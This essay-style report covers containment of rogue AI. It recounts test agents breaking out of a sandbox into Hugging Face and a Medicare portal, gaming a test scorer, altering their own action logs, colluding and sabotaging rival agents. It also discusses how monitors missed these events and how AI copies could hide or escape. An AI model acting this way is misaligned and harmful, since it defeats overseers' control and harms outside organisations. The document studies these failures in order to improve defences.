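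The assessment also covered only one month, from 16 February to 16 March. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

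## The July 2026 breach by OpenAI agents

METR's assessment of agents inside AI companies ended in March 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched these agents itself. The models kept running on OpenAI's computers and reached other organisations' machines from there, without copying themselves across the internet.

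The breach therefore doesn't show how fast a self-replicating AI would spread, but it is a good test of surveillance. It went unnoticed for eleven days, even though conditions favoured the defenders. OpenAI owned the computers, kept records of what ran on them, could read the agents' written reasoning and could switch everything off.

### How a test became a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory, and they exploited flaws in that server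 to reach the internet.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the server.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have hoped mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it, though the check that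 worried them most did not exist. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for answers.

Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted, so the number had doubled about every half hour. Growth then slowed, and the total reached 76 after six hours. The agents mostly found the board because they were all probing the same server, much as a whole street can fall ill from one contaminated well. Closing the shared source stops that kind of outbreak, unless another source opens.

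### From the first notes to disclosure

The dates below come from OpenAI's report, except that Wijk and colleagues give the date on which Hugging Face cut the agents off.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents leave one another notes on the server and later use it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team sees some of this activity. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the run continue. |
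| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the server. OpenAI finds the intrusion, takes the server offline and rebuilds it. |
| 7 July | Testing resumes. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests. |
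| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face breach, informs the company and begins wider containment. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. They went from controlling one program there to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

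OpenAI's monitoring did not help end that attack. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The alert on 19 July concerned a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and staff linked it to the earlier attack only after finding Hugging Face login details among the agents' files.

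### Warnings that nobody connected

OpenAI had three warnings before the agents got out again on 8 July. In May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The crash on 4 July exposed the intrusion. OpenAI says even after the crash, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

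A rumour register like those in India's smallpox programme would have shown three entries for the same server in six weeks. Indian staff also treated any doubtful case as smallpox until they had ruled it out, whereas OpenAI did the opposite on 27 June.

The alert had detected an agent scanning the internal network for ways into other machines. A hacking test can be expected to produce such behaviour, which makes the decision easier to understand. The smallpox rash was hard to mistake, but an agent breaking out of a hacking test can look much like one doing its assigned work, and better record-keeping alone would not solve that problem.

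### A clean-up without a watch

OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and brought the rebuilt server online early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents had found another way through and used the server to reach an outside website. Fixing the known flaws did not stop them, just as a single patch would not stop an adaptive worm.

Smallpox teams kept watching a village for weeks after vaccinating it. OpenAI restarted the tests the day after its repairs. It did not need to wait for weeks, but if it had watched the repaired server closely for the first few days, it would probably have caught the new board, which soon held thousands of messages.

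The rebuild also left the source of the behaviour, the research model, in place. In disease-control terms, the model was a reservoir. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the earlier board, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded the use of improvised channels like it. After the rebuild, agents running on that model built a new board on the clean server.

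On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator control. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the research model and its close relatives, but six days later it found another version still in use on its own computers. OpenAI had overlooked this version, much as some laboratories overlooked smallpox virus in their own stores.

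### Records that the agents could change

Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of them, or about 7 percent. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. Subtler changes would be harder to find, so the true share could be higher.

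OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with altered passages in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the logs and transcripts are different copies of the record. Neither report resolves this.

Children's scars gave smallpox surveyors evidence that nobody could alter. The closest equivalent in July was Hugging Face's investigation, which had found the name of OpenAI's server. That evidence was on another company's computers, and it helped confirm the link within a day of OpenAI's alert. Defenders pursuing a rogue AI would need similar records, stored where the AI cannot write to them.

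The outside review also had less freedom than the smallpox commissions, whose members could choose which villages to visit. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May and the later intrusion into its own systems. It could also redact non-public information from the published report, though Wijk and colleagues say the redactions did not affect their conclusions except where noted. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time.

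Many transcripts ran to millions of words or parts of words, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about US$400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had lied. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). Reading transcripts is a typical job for a bounded service, but people who cannot check its findings rely on its judgement almost as much as they would on an autonomous pursuer's.

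### An illustration of what the delay could cost

These agents were not replicating, so the following figures illustrate what the same delay would mean against a system that was. Eleven days passed between the renewed activity on 8 July and the alert on 19 July. If the number of copies doubles every three days, which is one reading of the forecast for cheap household devices, it grows in that time by a factor of

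2^(11/3) ≈ 13.

Delay can also let an outbreak grow beyond what responders can contain. Suppose there are ten copies on the first day, producing two or three new ones a day, and a team can remove 20 a day. The team could easily remove them all. If the team starts eleven days later, it faces about 127 copies producing about 29 new ones a day, and it falls further behind every day.

The delay is 22 days counting from the alert on 27 June, during which the number of copies would grow about 160-fold. Counting from 26 May, it is 54 days, or 18 doublings, which would turn one copy into about 260,000 if there were enough vulnerable machines.

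After receiving the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own store. A replicator that doubled every three days would have grown by about 5 percent over the same period, so late detection would account for nearly all of its growth. One that doubled every three hours would have grown more than threefold while staff investigated.

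### OpenAI's reply and its planned changes

OpenAI replies that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity. One of these safeguards is a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran it on records of the attack, and in preliminary tests it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also found that its standard product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task.

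These results are reassuring for OpenAI's customers but matter less for pursuing a rogue AI. OpenAI had deliberately left the safeguards off, and a system that had escaped, or that a criminal had built from an open-weight model, would not be running them either.

OpenAI also says that its current surveillance of agents' written reasoning, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, staff working as fast as they did on 19 July could have prevented the breach. But OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, knowing what to look for. The method also depends on agents writing down what they intend. These agents did, and they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, although they worked hard to alter records of their actions.

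OpenAI plans to isolate tests more strictly, set decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and run frequent attacks with its own models to look for weaknesses. It is also writing a protocol for which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after suspicious activity surfaces, and severe alerts will page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is close to the Indian rule for doubtful cases and would probably have stopped the run on 27 June.

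The two half-hours add up to about an hour, which would be fast enough against a replicator that needed two and a half hours to make each copy, but not against one that needed 50 minutes. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert. It could act without a person's approval, but it could only stop work on OpenAI's own machines, so it would remain a bounded service.

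Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that relying only on more secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. Cotra wants models that have no motive to cheat, and rules that apply to every company. OpenAI's plan includes changes to training meant to discourage such behaviour.

### Late notice to governments

OpenAI's agents had also broken into a government system in Australia. Before dawn on 19 June, an agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

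Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator knew.

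News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to send the email, which then took nine days to get through the Australian government. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about OpenAI's delay. His government was also slow compared with Indian health workers in 1975, who cabled each confirmed smallpox outbreak to New Delhi. Australia has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

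More cases emerged in September, and outsiders found several of them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026), and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. Fortune (2026) then reported that researchers had traced agents to 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

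OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour and published its first six reports under it on 17 September (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It published four more reports on 16 October. OpenAI rated two of these incidents "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

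According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a European code of practice gives AI companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to people, property or the environment. The clock starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach a day after linking it to its agents, so it would have met a five-day limit even though it took eleven days to notice anything. In the Medicare case, a five-day limit would have removed most of the 29-day wait before the email, but none of the time before OpenAI found the breach. The wiki posts might not have required a report, because they don't clearly fit any of the code's categories.

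Penalties can also discourage reporting, as they did for smallpox in Bangladesh. Wijk and colleagues say they worry that their investigation might make companies less willing to invite outsiders in. Companies would have more reason to look for problems early and report what they find if the penalty for failing to report an incident were heavier than the penalty for the incident itself.

In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting that the company had dictated the terms of the outside review and allowed data from only one week. The agreed period was longer than that, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Fifteen states have demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating.

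In October, the European Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), and could open formal investigations that month or in January. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. If they are right, companies would face the least scrutiny during testing, when they run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

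## Proposals for hunting a rogue AI

OpenAI could end the July breach by stopping work on its own computers, but nobody could stop an AI that way if its copies were running on other people's machines all over the world. Proposals for dealing with such an AI differ mainly in who would make the decisions. People could investigate the copies and shut them down themselves, or direct bounded services that do the fastest and most laborious parts of the job. Defenders could also release an autonomous pursuer that chooses its own targets and methods.

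### Security work as a set of services

The argument for bounded services predates today's AI agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed building very capable AI out of such services. For example, a translation service might need to know a lot about history and chemistry to translate well, but its work ends when it has produced the text.

Drexler divides security work in the same way. Some AI systems would invent attacks and others would design defences against them, in simulations that give the defenders far more resources. People would install the surviving defences before any dangerous agent appeared. Surveillance services would then estimate the most that each untrusted actor could physically do, and other services would block the threats. No AI system would need to decide what the world should be like.

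Drexler separates tactics from strategy when discussing how quickly decisions must be made. Computers already launch defensive missiles and trade shares because people are too slow. Strategy changes more slowly, and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people a list of excellent options. A leader in a hurry could pick one by instinct. American planners have revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. People can likewise take their time approving a rule that a machine will carry out in milliseconds.

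The plan depends on defenders having time to prepare. Drexler describes a world where defences are in place before dangerous agents arrive, but by October 2026 agents had already broken into several organisations while companies were still designing their alarms. Drexler also accepts that people with bad intentions could use the same services to build dangerous agents.

AI systems would also have to check one another's work, and they might collude against the people relying on them. Drexler expected collusion to be fragile and easy to disrupt. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In a pricing game, three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one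 another's prices to the penny through a public list. Checkers built from different models and rewarded for catching one another might behave better, but defenders would have to test that.

### Patching as vaccination

Finding and patching software flaws has the best evidence of any security service and is the closest counterpart to vaccination. A patch protects a machine before any copy of the AI reaches it, so it works without anyone having to chase the copies.

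DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched widely used open-source programs for planted flaws and wrote patches without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, taking about 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

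In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software first. Anthropic thought the model was too good at hacking for general release. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Attackers would benefit from that jump at least as much as defenders, so much of the project's value lay in giving defenders access first.

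Anthropic has also tested how best to organise such a search. It gave 45 agents running on Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects, and they found 266. Other agents, working alone on assigned sections of the core code, found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. Roughly half of the forum group's flaws were outside the core code, and when Anthropic excluded those, the two methods were about equally efficient.

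Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, which allows a rough estimate of how many neither group had found. The forum group had found 12 of the other group's 21 flaws, or 57 percent. If the 133 or so flaws it found in the core code were also 57 percent of the total there, the total was about 233. The two groups together had found 142, leaving about 90 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because copies of one model tend to find the same flaws, so their lists overlap more than those of independent searchers would.

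Automated patching looks more like partial vaccination than immunity, because each patch closes only one way in and somebody still has to install it. So far, AI has sped up writing patches more than it has sped up installing them on old devices whose makers no longer support them.

Partial protection would still make pursuit much easier, as earlier vaccination did for the smallpox teams. If patches protect 60 percent of the machines that a copy would otherwise take over, an R of 5 falls to 2, and responders need to prevent just over half of new infections instead of 80 percent. New copies also appear more slowly, which gives responders more time to find existing ones.

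### Plans for a human-led response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what authorities might do once a system is beyond anyone's control, dividing the response into containment, threat neutralisation and recovery. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralisation removes any copies that survive containment. It has to happen before anyone reconnects the machines, or the outbreak will start again from nearly the same point. Recovery repairs the damage done by both the AI and the response.

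A rogue AI could hide until people want to return to normal. In Gruetzemacher's example, the AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when the authorities appear to be relaxing their measures. A fixed waiting period, like the one used in the smallpox campaign, would not protect against this.

Gruetzemacher recommends different measures for accidents and for adversaries. If automated systems are interacting too fast for anyone to oversee, "circuit breakers" can halt them automatically, as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash and nuclear reactors shut themselves down. Circuit breakers are easy to reset, and governments could install them now with little political difficulty. Against an AI that is resisting control, officials would escalate by stages. They would first isolate particular systems,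 then shut down networks and deny the AI computing power, and at the extreme switch off power grids, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse. Each stage needs higher-level authorisation and stays in force until officials have verified that the threat is gone.

This division gives the slower procedure to the more dangerous opponent. Gruetzemacher recognises that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and allows for circuit breakers with very high thresholds in extreme cases. Officials would probably need more circuit breakers than that. Isolating a single data centre is a modest step that a government could authorise in advance, for an adversary as well as for an accident.

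The plan also leaves out detection and verification, without which a response can't begin. OpenAI took eleven days to notice the renewed activity in July, and Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its own models, the earliest from April, only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

RAND's exercise gives some idea of how officials would cope. Smith and colleagues ran it four times from the spring of 2025, with 11 to 14 players in each two-hour session. About a third of the players were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. The players first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the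 world.

In the first part, the players did not know who was attacking, and the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. An attack by China would have required military preparations against China, while rapid cooperation with China would have been the best response to a rogue AI. The players found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

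Once they knew the culprit, all the groups wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but did not know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could coordinate the shutdown with the manufacturers. Some players asked for rules of engagement for this kind of opponent to be written in advance. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and computer networks needed to organise the response.

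The exercise is good evidence that the players lacked plans and tools, but weak evidence that human teams would fail even with plans and tools, because the agents in the scenario had a worldwide head start. Smallpox teams would also have looked hopeless if judged only by the outbreak in Bihar in May 1974.

### Whether people could find the copies

A rogue AI could earn or steal money and rent computers, or persuade people to buy them on its behalf, instead of relying on hacked household devices. In a 2024 analysis published by METR, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes thought that rogue agents might hide computing clusters so well that authorities could not practically track them all down. At the time, graphics processors were widely available with few checks on buyers, and a country that wanted the business could keep its rules lax even if others tightened theirs.

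The usual reply is that larger operations are easier to detect. An AI that does more work sends more messages, moves more money and leaves more victims who complain. Large models are also hard to hide. One with 10 terabytes of weights would need about 20 servers with eight data-centre GPUs each. At roughly 10 kilowatts per server, they would draw 200 kilowatts, enough to power well over a hundred homes. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested needed only one GPU, so the easiest systems to hide are probably the less capable ones.

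But an AI could divide a large operation into many small cells that know little about one another. Suppose investigators have a 10 percent chance each month of finding any given cell. If the cells set up no new ones, about eight of 100 will remain after two years. The average cell lasts ten months, so if each sets up more than one new cell in that time, the total grows even as investigators keep finding them.

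Both sides could therefore be right. If cells become easier to find as they grow or multiply, the authorities can hold the total below some level without ever reaching zero. That would be containment in the sense used for diseases, and it might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The work would also have to continue indefinitely, as polio vaccination has.

Investigators would need help from the people who rent out computers, but those people profit from not questioning their customers. In India, the smallpox programme paid anyone who reported a new outbreak. A government could likewise pay landlords and data-centre staff to report suspicious computer clusters, and require sellers of advanced chips to keep records of who holds them.

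### Last resorts

Vermeer considered what the United States could do alone, at short notice and worldwide, if a rogue AI threatened a catastrophe. The assessment leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and compares only extreme options. It therefore does not show that any of the extreme options would work better than well-prepared teams with ordinary tools.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send electromagnetic pulses towards the ground and might destroy electronics there. A single weapon produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 weapons to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field inside tenfold, and data centres might be among the better-protected buildings. The pulse could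 also ruin power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer doubts that this is a workable option.

Shutting down the internet would do less direct damage, but it is hard to do completely. Vermeer examines several ways:

- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. Most of the internet would become unreachable, but the United States would need control of many foreign companies at once.
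- The operators of the 13 root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators have headquarters on American territory. Stored copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day, though, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Crews could disconnect the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and groups of undersea cables. This might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would still carry some.

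These measures would slow the copies down without removing any of them. People would then have to organise the removal without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining options are AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to keep changing to compete with it. Designers might build in a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI could find and use it first.

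A hunter/killer AI would spread to infected machines and remove the rogue AI's copies. It would need to break into computers, outmatch an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that staying under control conflicts with outmatching the opponent, because restrictions that keep a hunter safe may also make it lose to an unrestricted rival. The hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, a great advantage over a rogue AI that had to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but still considers them highly speculative.

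Vermeer and Gruetzemacher differ over when to use a hunter. Vermeer suggests that AI tools could attack the rogue AI first, and that an internet shutdown could then limit any further spread. Gruetzemacher would contain the AI first and keep hunters for neutralisation, because hunters cannot cut off its computers and networks at once. The order affects how much independence a hunter needs. After containment, the rogue AI's copies can no longer spread quickly, so people would have time to approve each removal. A hunter released before containment would have to act faster, against an AI still at full strength.

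### A worm released to remove a worm

Someone has already tried a self-spreading cure for a computer worm. On 11 August 2003 the Blaster worm began infecting Windows computers through a flaw Microsoft had patched the month before. A week later an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and searched for others to infect. The programmer had set it to delete itself in 2004.

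Welchia often did what its author seems to have intended on individual computers, but it caused serious trouble on networks. Each copy sent out signals to find more machines, and the traffic overwhelmed organisations with many infected computers. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September, the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants was down for several hours.

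Welchia hardly exercised any judgement, so its failure is weak evidence about whether an intelligent hunter would choose bad targets. It did harm because it was a remedy that copied itself across networks whose owners had not agreed to it. The oral polio vaccine also spread beyond the people who had accepted it, and sometimes started outbreaks. Welchia's expiry date limited how long the trouble could last, but did not reduce the congestion in the meantime.

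### Agents that treated one another as enemies

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 provides evidence about judgement. Its researchers gave three copies of the same model access to one computer and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. Each copy started with no information about the others. The researchers did 120 runs for each model they tested, each lasting up to four hours.

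All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for rival programs and killed them. They also deployed self-replicating malware and disguised some malicious code as another agent's work. One agent planned to give its script a harmless name so the others wouldn't notice it.

Newer models made peace more often. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end at all. In some runs, the newer models locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic concluded that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can use force more quickly.

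Nobody had told these agents to hunt anything, and all of them had legitimate jobs. That makes the result more worrying for a hunter, which would constantly meet programs belonging to computer owners, security companies and other governments, and would have to distinguish them from a rogue AI imitating them. The improvement in the newer models is encouraging, but it only partly applies to a hunter. A hunter that made a truce with the rogue AI would have failed, so its designers would have to discourage truces, which ended most of these conflicts.

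### The argument for an autonomous pursuer

The argument for releasing a hunter that acts on its own judgement has four premises:

1. Rogue copies spread too quickly for a person to approve each response.
2. They change their methods, so instructions that people write beforehand soon stop working.
3. A system that can act at once and devise its own methods would remove more copies than people with limited tools could.
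4. People could keep control of this system, or would lose less by losing control of it than they would by doing without it.

The claim about speed is plausible for some kinds of spread. At the speeds seen in laboratory tests, defenders might have about two and a half hours to remove the average copy, and a person who had to study each infected machine would fall behind.

However, people can control a response without approving each step. They can authorise a rule once, as the judge did for PlugX, and let a machine apply it. Isolation also gives them more time to respond. If defenders divide a network so that each copy can reach only a tenth as many vulnerable machines, and spread slows in proportion, two and a half hours become 25 hours.

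The drawback of fast rules is the number of mistakes. Suppose a rule disconnects any device that seems to be running a copy, and 10,000 devices out of a billion are running one. If the rule wrongly flags one healthy device in 1,000, it disconnects about a million of them, so at least 99 percent of the disconnected devices are healthy. Checking a million devices at five minutes each would take about 10,000 people one working day. That is a large effort, but India sent out about 81,000 workers for each smallpox search. The mistakes would also matter less if the automatic step were easy to undo. A rule could suspend a program or cut a connection at once, and leave deletion to a person. Hospitals and power stations would need separate treatment, because even a brief disconnection there could kill someone.

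The stronger reason for autonomy is that an AI worm can change its approach during a single attack, so a rule that detects one method of entry will miss the next.

Defenders can partly avoid this race by targeting what every copy needs. However it got in, a copy requires processing power, electricity and usually a network. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, point out that even a superintelligent system would remain subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. It could not send data through an unplugged cable, though it might persuade somebody to plug the cable back in. If a rule fails, a bounded service could propose several replacements within minutes and a person could choose one, as Drexler suggests. This would be slower than a hunter that rewrote its own rules, but perhaps fast enough once isolation had slowed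 the spread.

There is little evidence that an autonomous hunter would remove more copies. It would first have to get into the infected machines, and Vermeer notes that a rogue AI might close the flaws it had entered through, which would keep a hunter out too. A company or a court can open many of those machines without breaking in, so human authority would sometimes give access to machines that hacking could not.

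Many hunters could also make the same mistake at once. In Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents that started work together chose the same name for their part of a project. If thousands of hunters ran on one model, a disguise that fooled one would probably fool most of them. Hunters would also have to decide which sources to believe, and a rogue AI could corrupt more than one. When only one of four sources frequently lied, Mythos 5 made the right choice about 85 percent of the time, but two older models fell to about 62 percent.

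A rogue AI could benefit from capturing a hunter, which would carry tools for breaking into computers and perhaps passwords for the machines it was protecting. If the rogue AI had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of capturing a hunter in each encounter, then over 100,000 encounters it would almost certainly capture at least one. Capturing a tool that only installs patches would give it much less.

That leaves the question of whether the risk is worth taking. Let H be the harm that a rogue AI would do if people used only limited tools, and a the share of that harm that a hunter would prevent. Let q be the chance of losing control of the hunter, and K the further harm it would then do. Releasing it reduces the expected harm only if

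aH > qK.

A hunter able to defeat the rogue AI might be about as dangerous as the rogue AI itself. If K equals H, the condition becomes a > q. A hunter that would prevent an extra 10 percent of the harm is a bad choice if it has a 20 percent chance of escaping control. If limited tools had already failed and the hunter could prevent half the harm of a catastrophe, the same 20 percent risk would be worth taking. Nobody can yet estimate either number with confidence, and after the fighting in Anthropic's experiment it would be rash to assume that q is small.

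### What pursuit requires

A pursuer's "autonomy" combines several properties that a designer could provide separately: speed (acting before a person could approve the step), discretion (choosing targets and methods), persistence (continuing until something stops it), and self-replication (spreading by copying itself). Past and proposed pursuers have had different combinations of these properties.

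| Pursuer | Speed | Discretion | Persistence | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox epidemiologist | Low | High | Supervisors could recall them | No |
| PlugX deletion command | High | None | Until the warrant expired | No |
| Welchia | High | Very little | Until 2004 | Yes |
| Digital vermin (proposed) | High | Some | Indefinite without a kill switch | Yes |
| Hunter/killer AI (proposed) | High | High | Probably until recalled | Yes |

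Pursuers need to act fast when the copies spread quickly, and fixed rules can make that possible. They also need judgment to decide whether an odd program is a rogue copy and what to do if one is running on a hospital computer. Separate systems could meet these two needs, with a fast tool isolating a suspicious machine and a slower team deciding what to do with it.

The search as a whole must persist, since dormant copies may become active and stored weights may start new outbreaks. A public agency can keep it going by renewing its tools' permission every day or week. Each tool would stop without renewal, so a captured or faulty one would not run for years. A rogue AI could try to interrupt the renewals, so defenders would need a secure way to send them.

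Self-replication is the property a hunter program could most easily do without. Viruses and worms copy themselves because no one distributes them, but defenders can send a tool directly to millions of machines through software companies, internet providers and data centres. Self-replication would help mainly on machines whose owners or governments refused access. Using it there would mean breaking in, and a government that found the hunter on its networks might take it for an attack.

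The hardest case for limited tools would be one where the copies spread within minutes, survive attempts at isolation, change too quickly for people to revise the rules, and occupy machines that no cooperative authority can reach. A hunter with wide discretion might then be the only way left to remove them. But it would be facing the opponent most able to deceive or capture it, and its makers could not have safely tested it against such an opponent beforehand.
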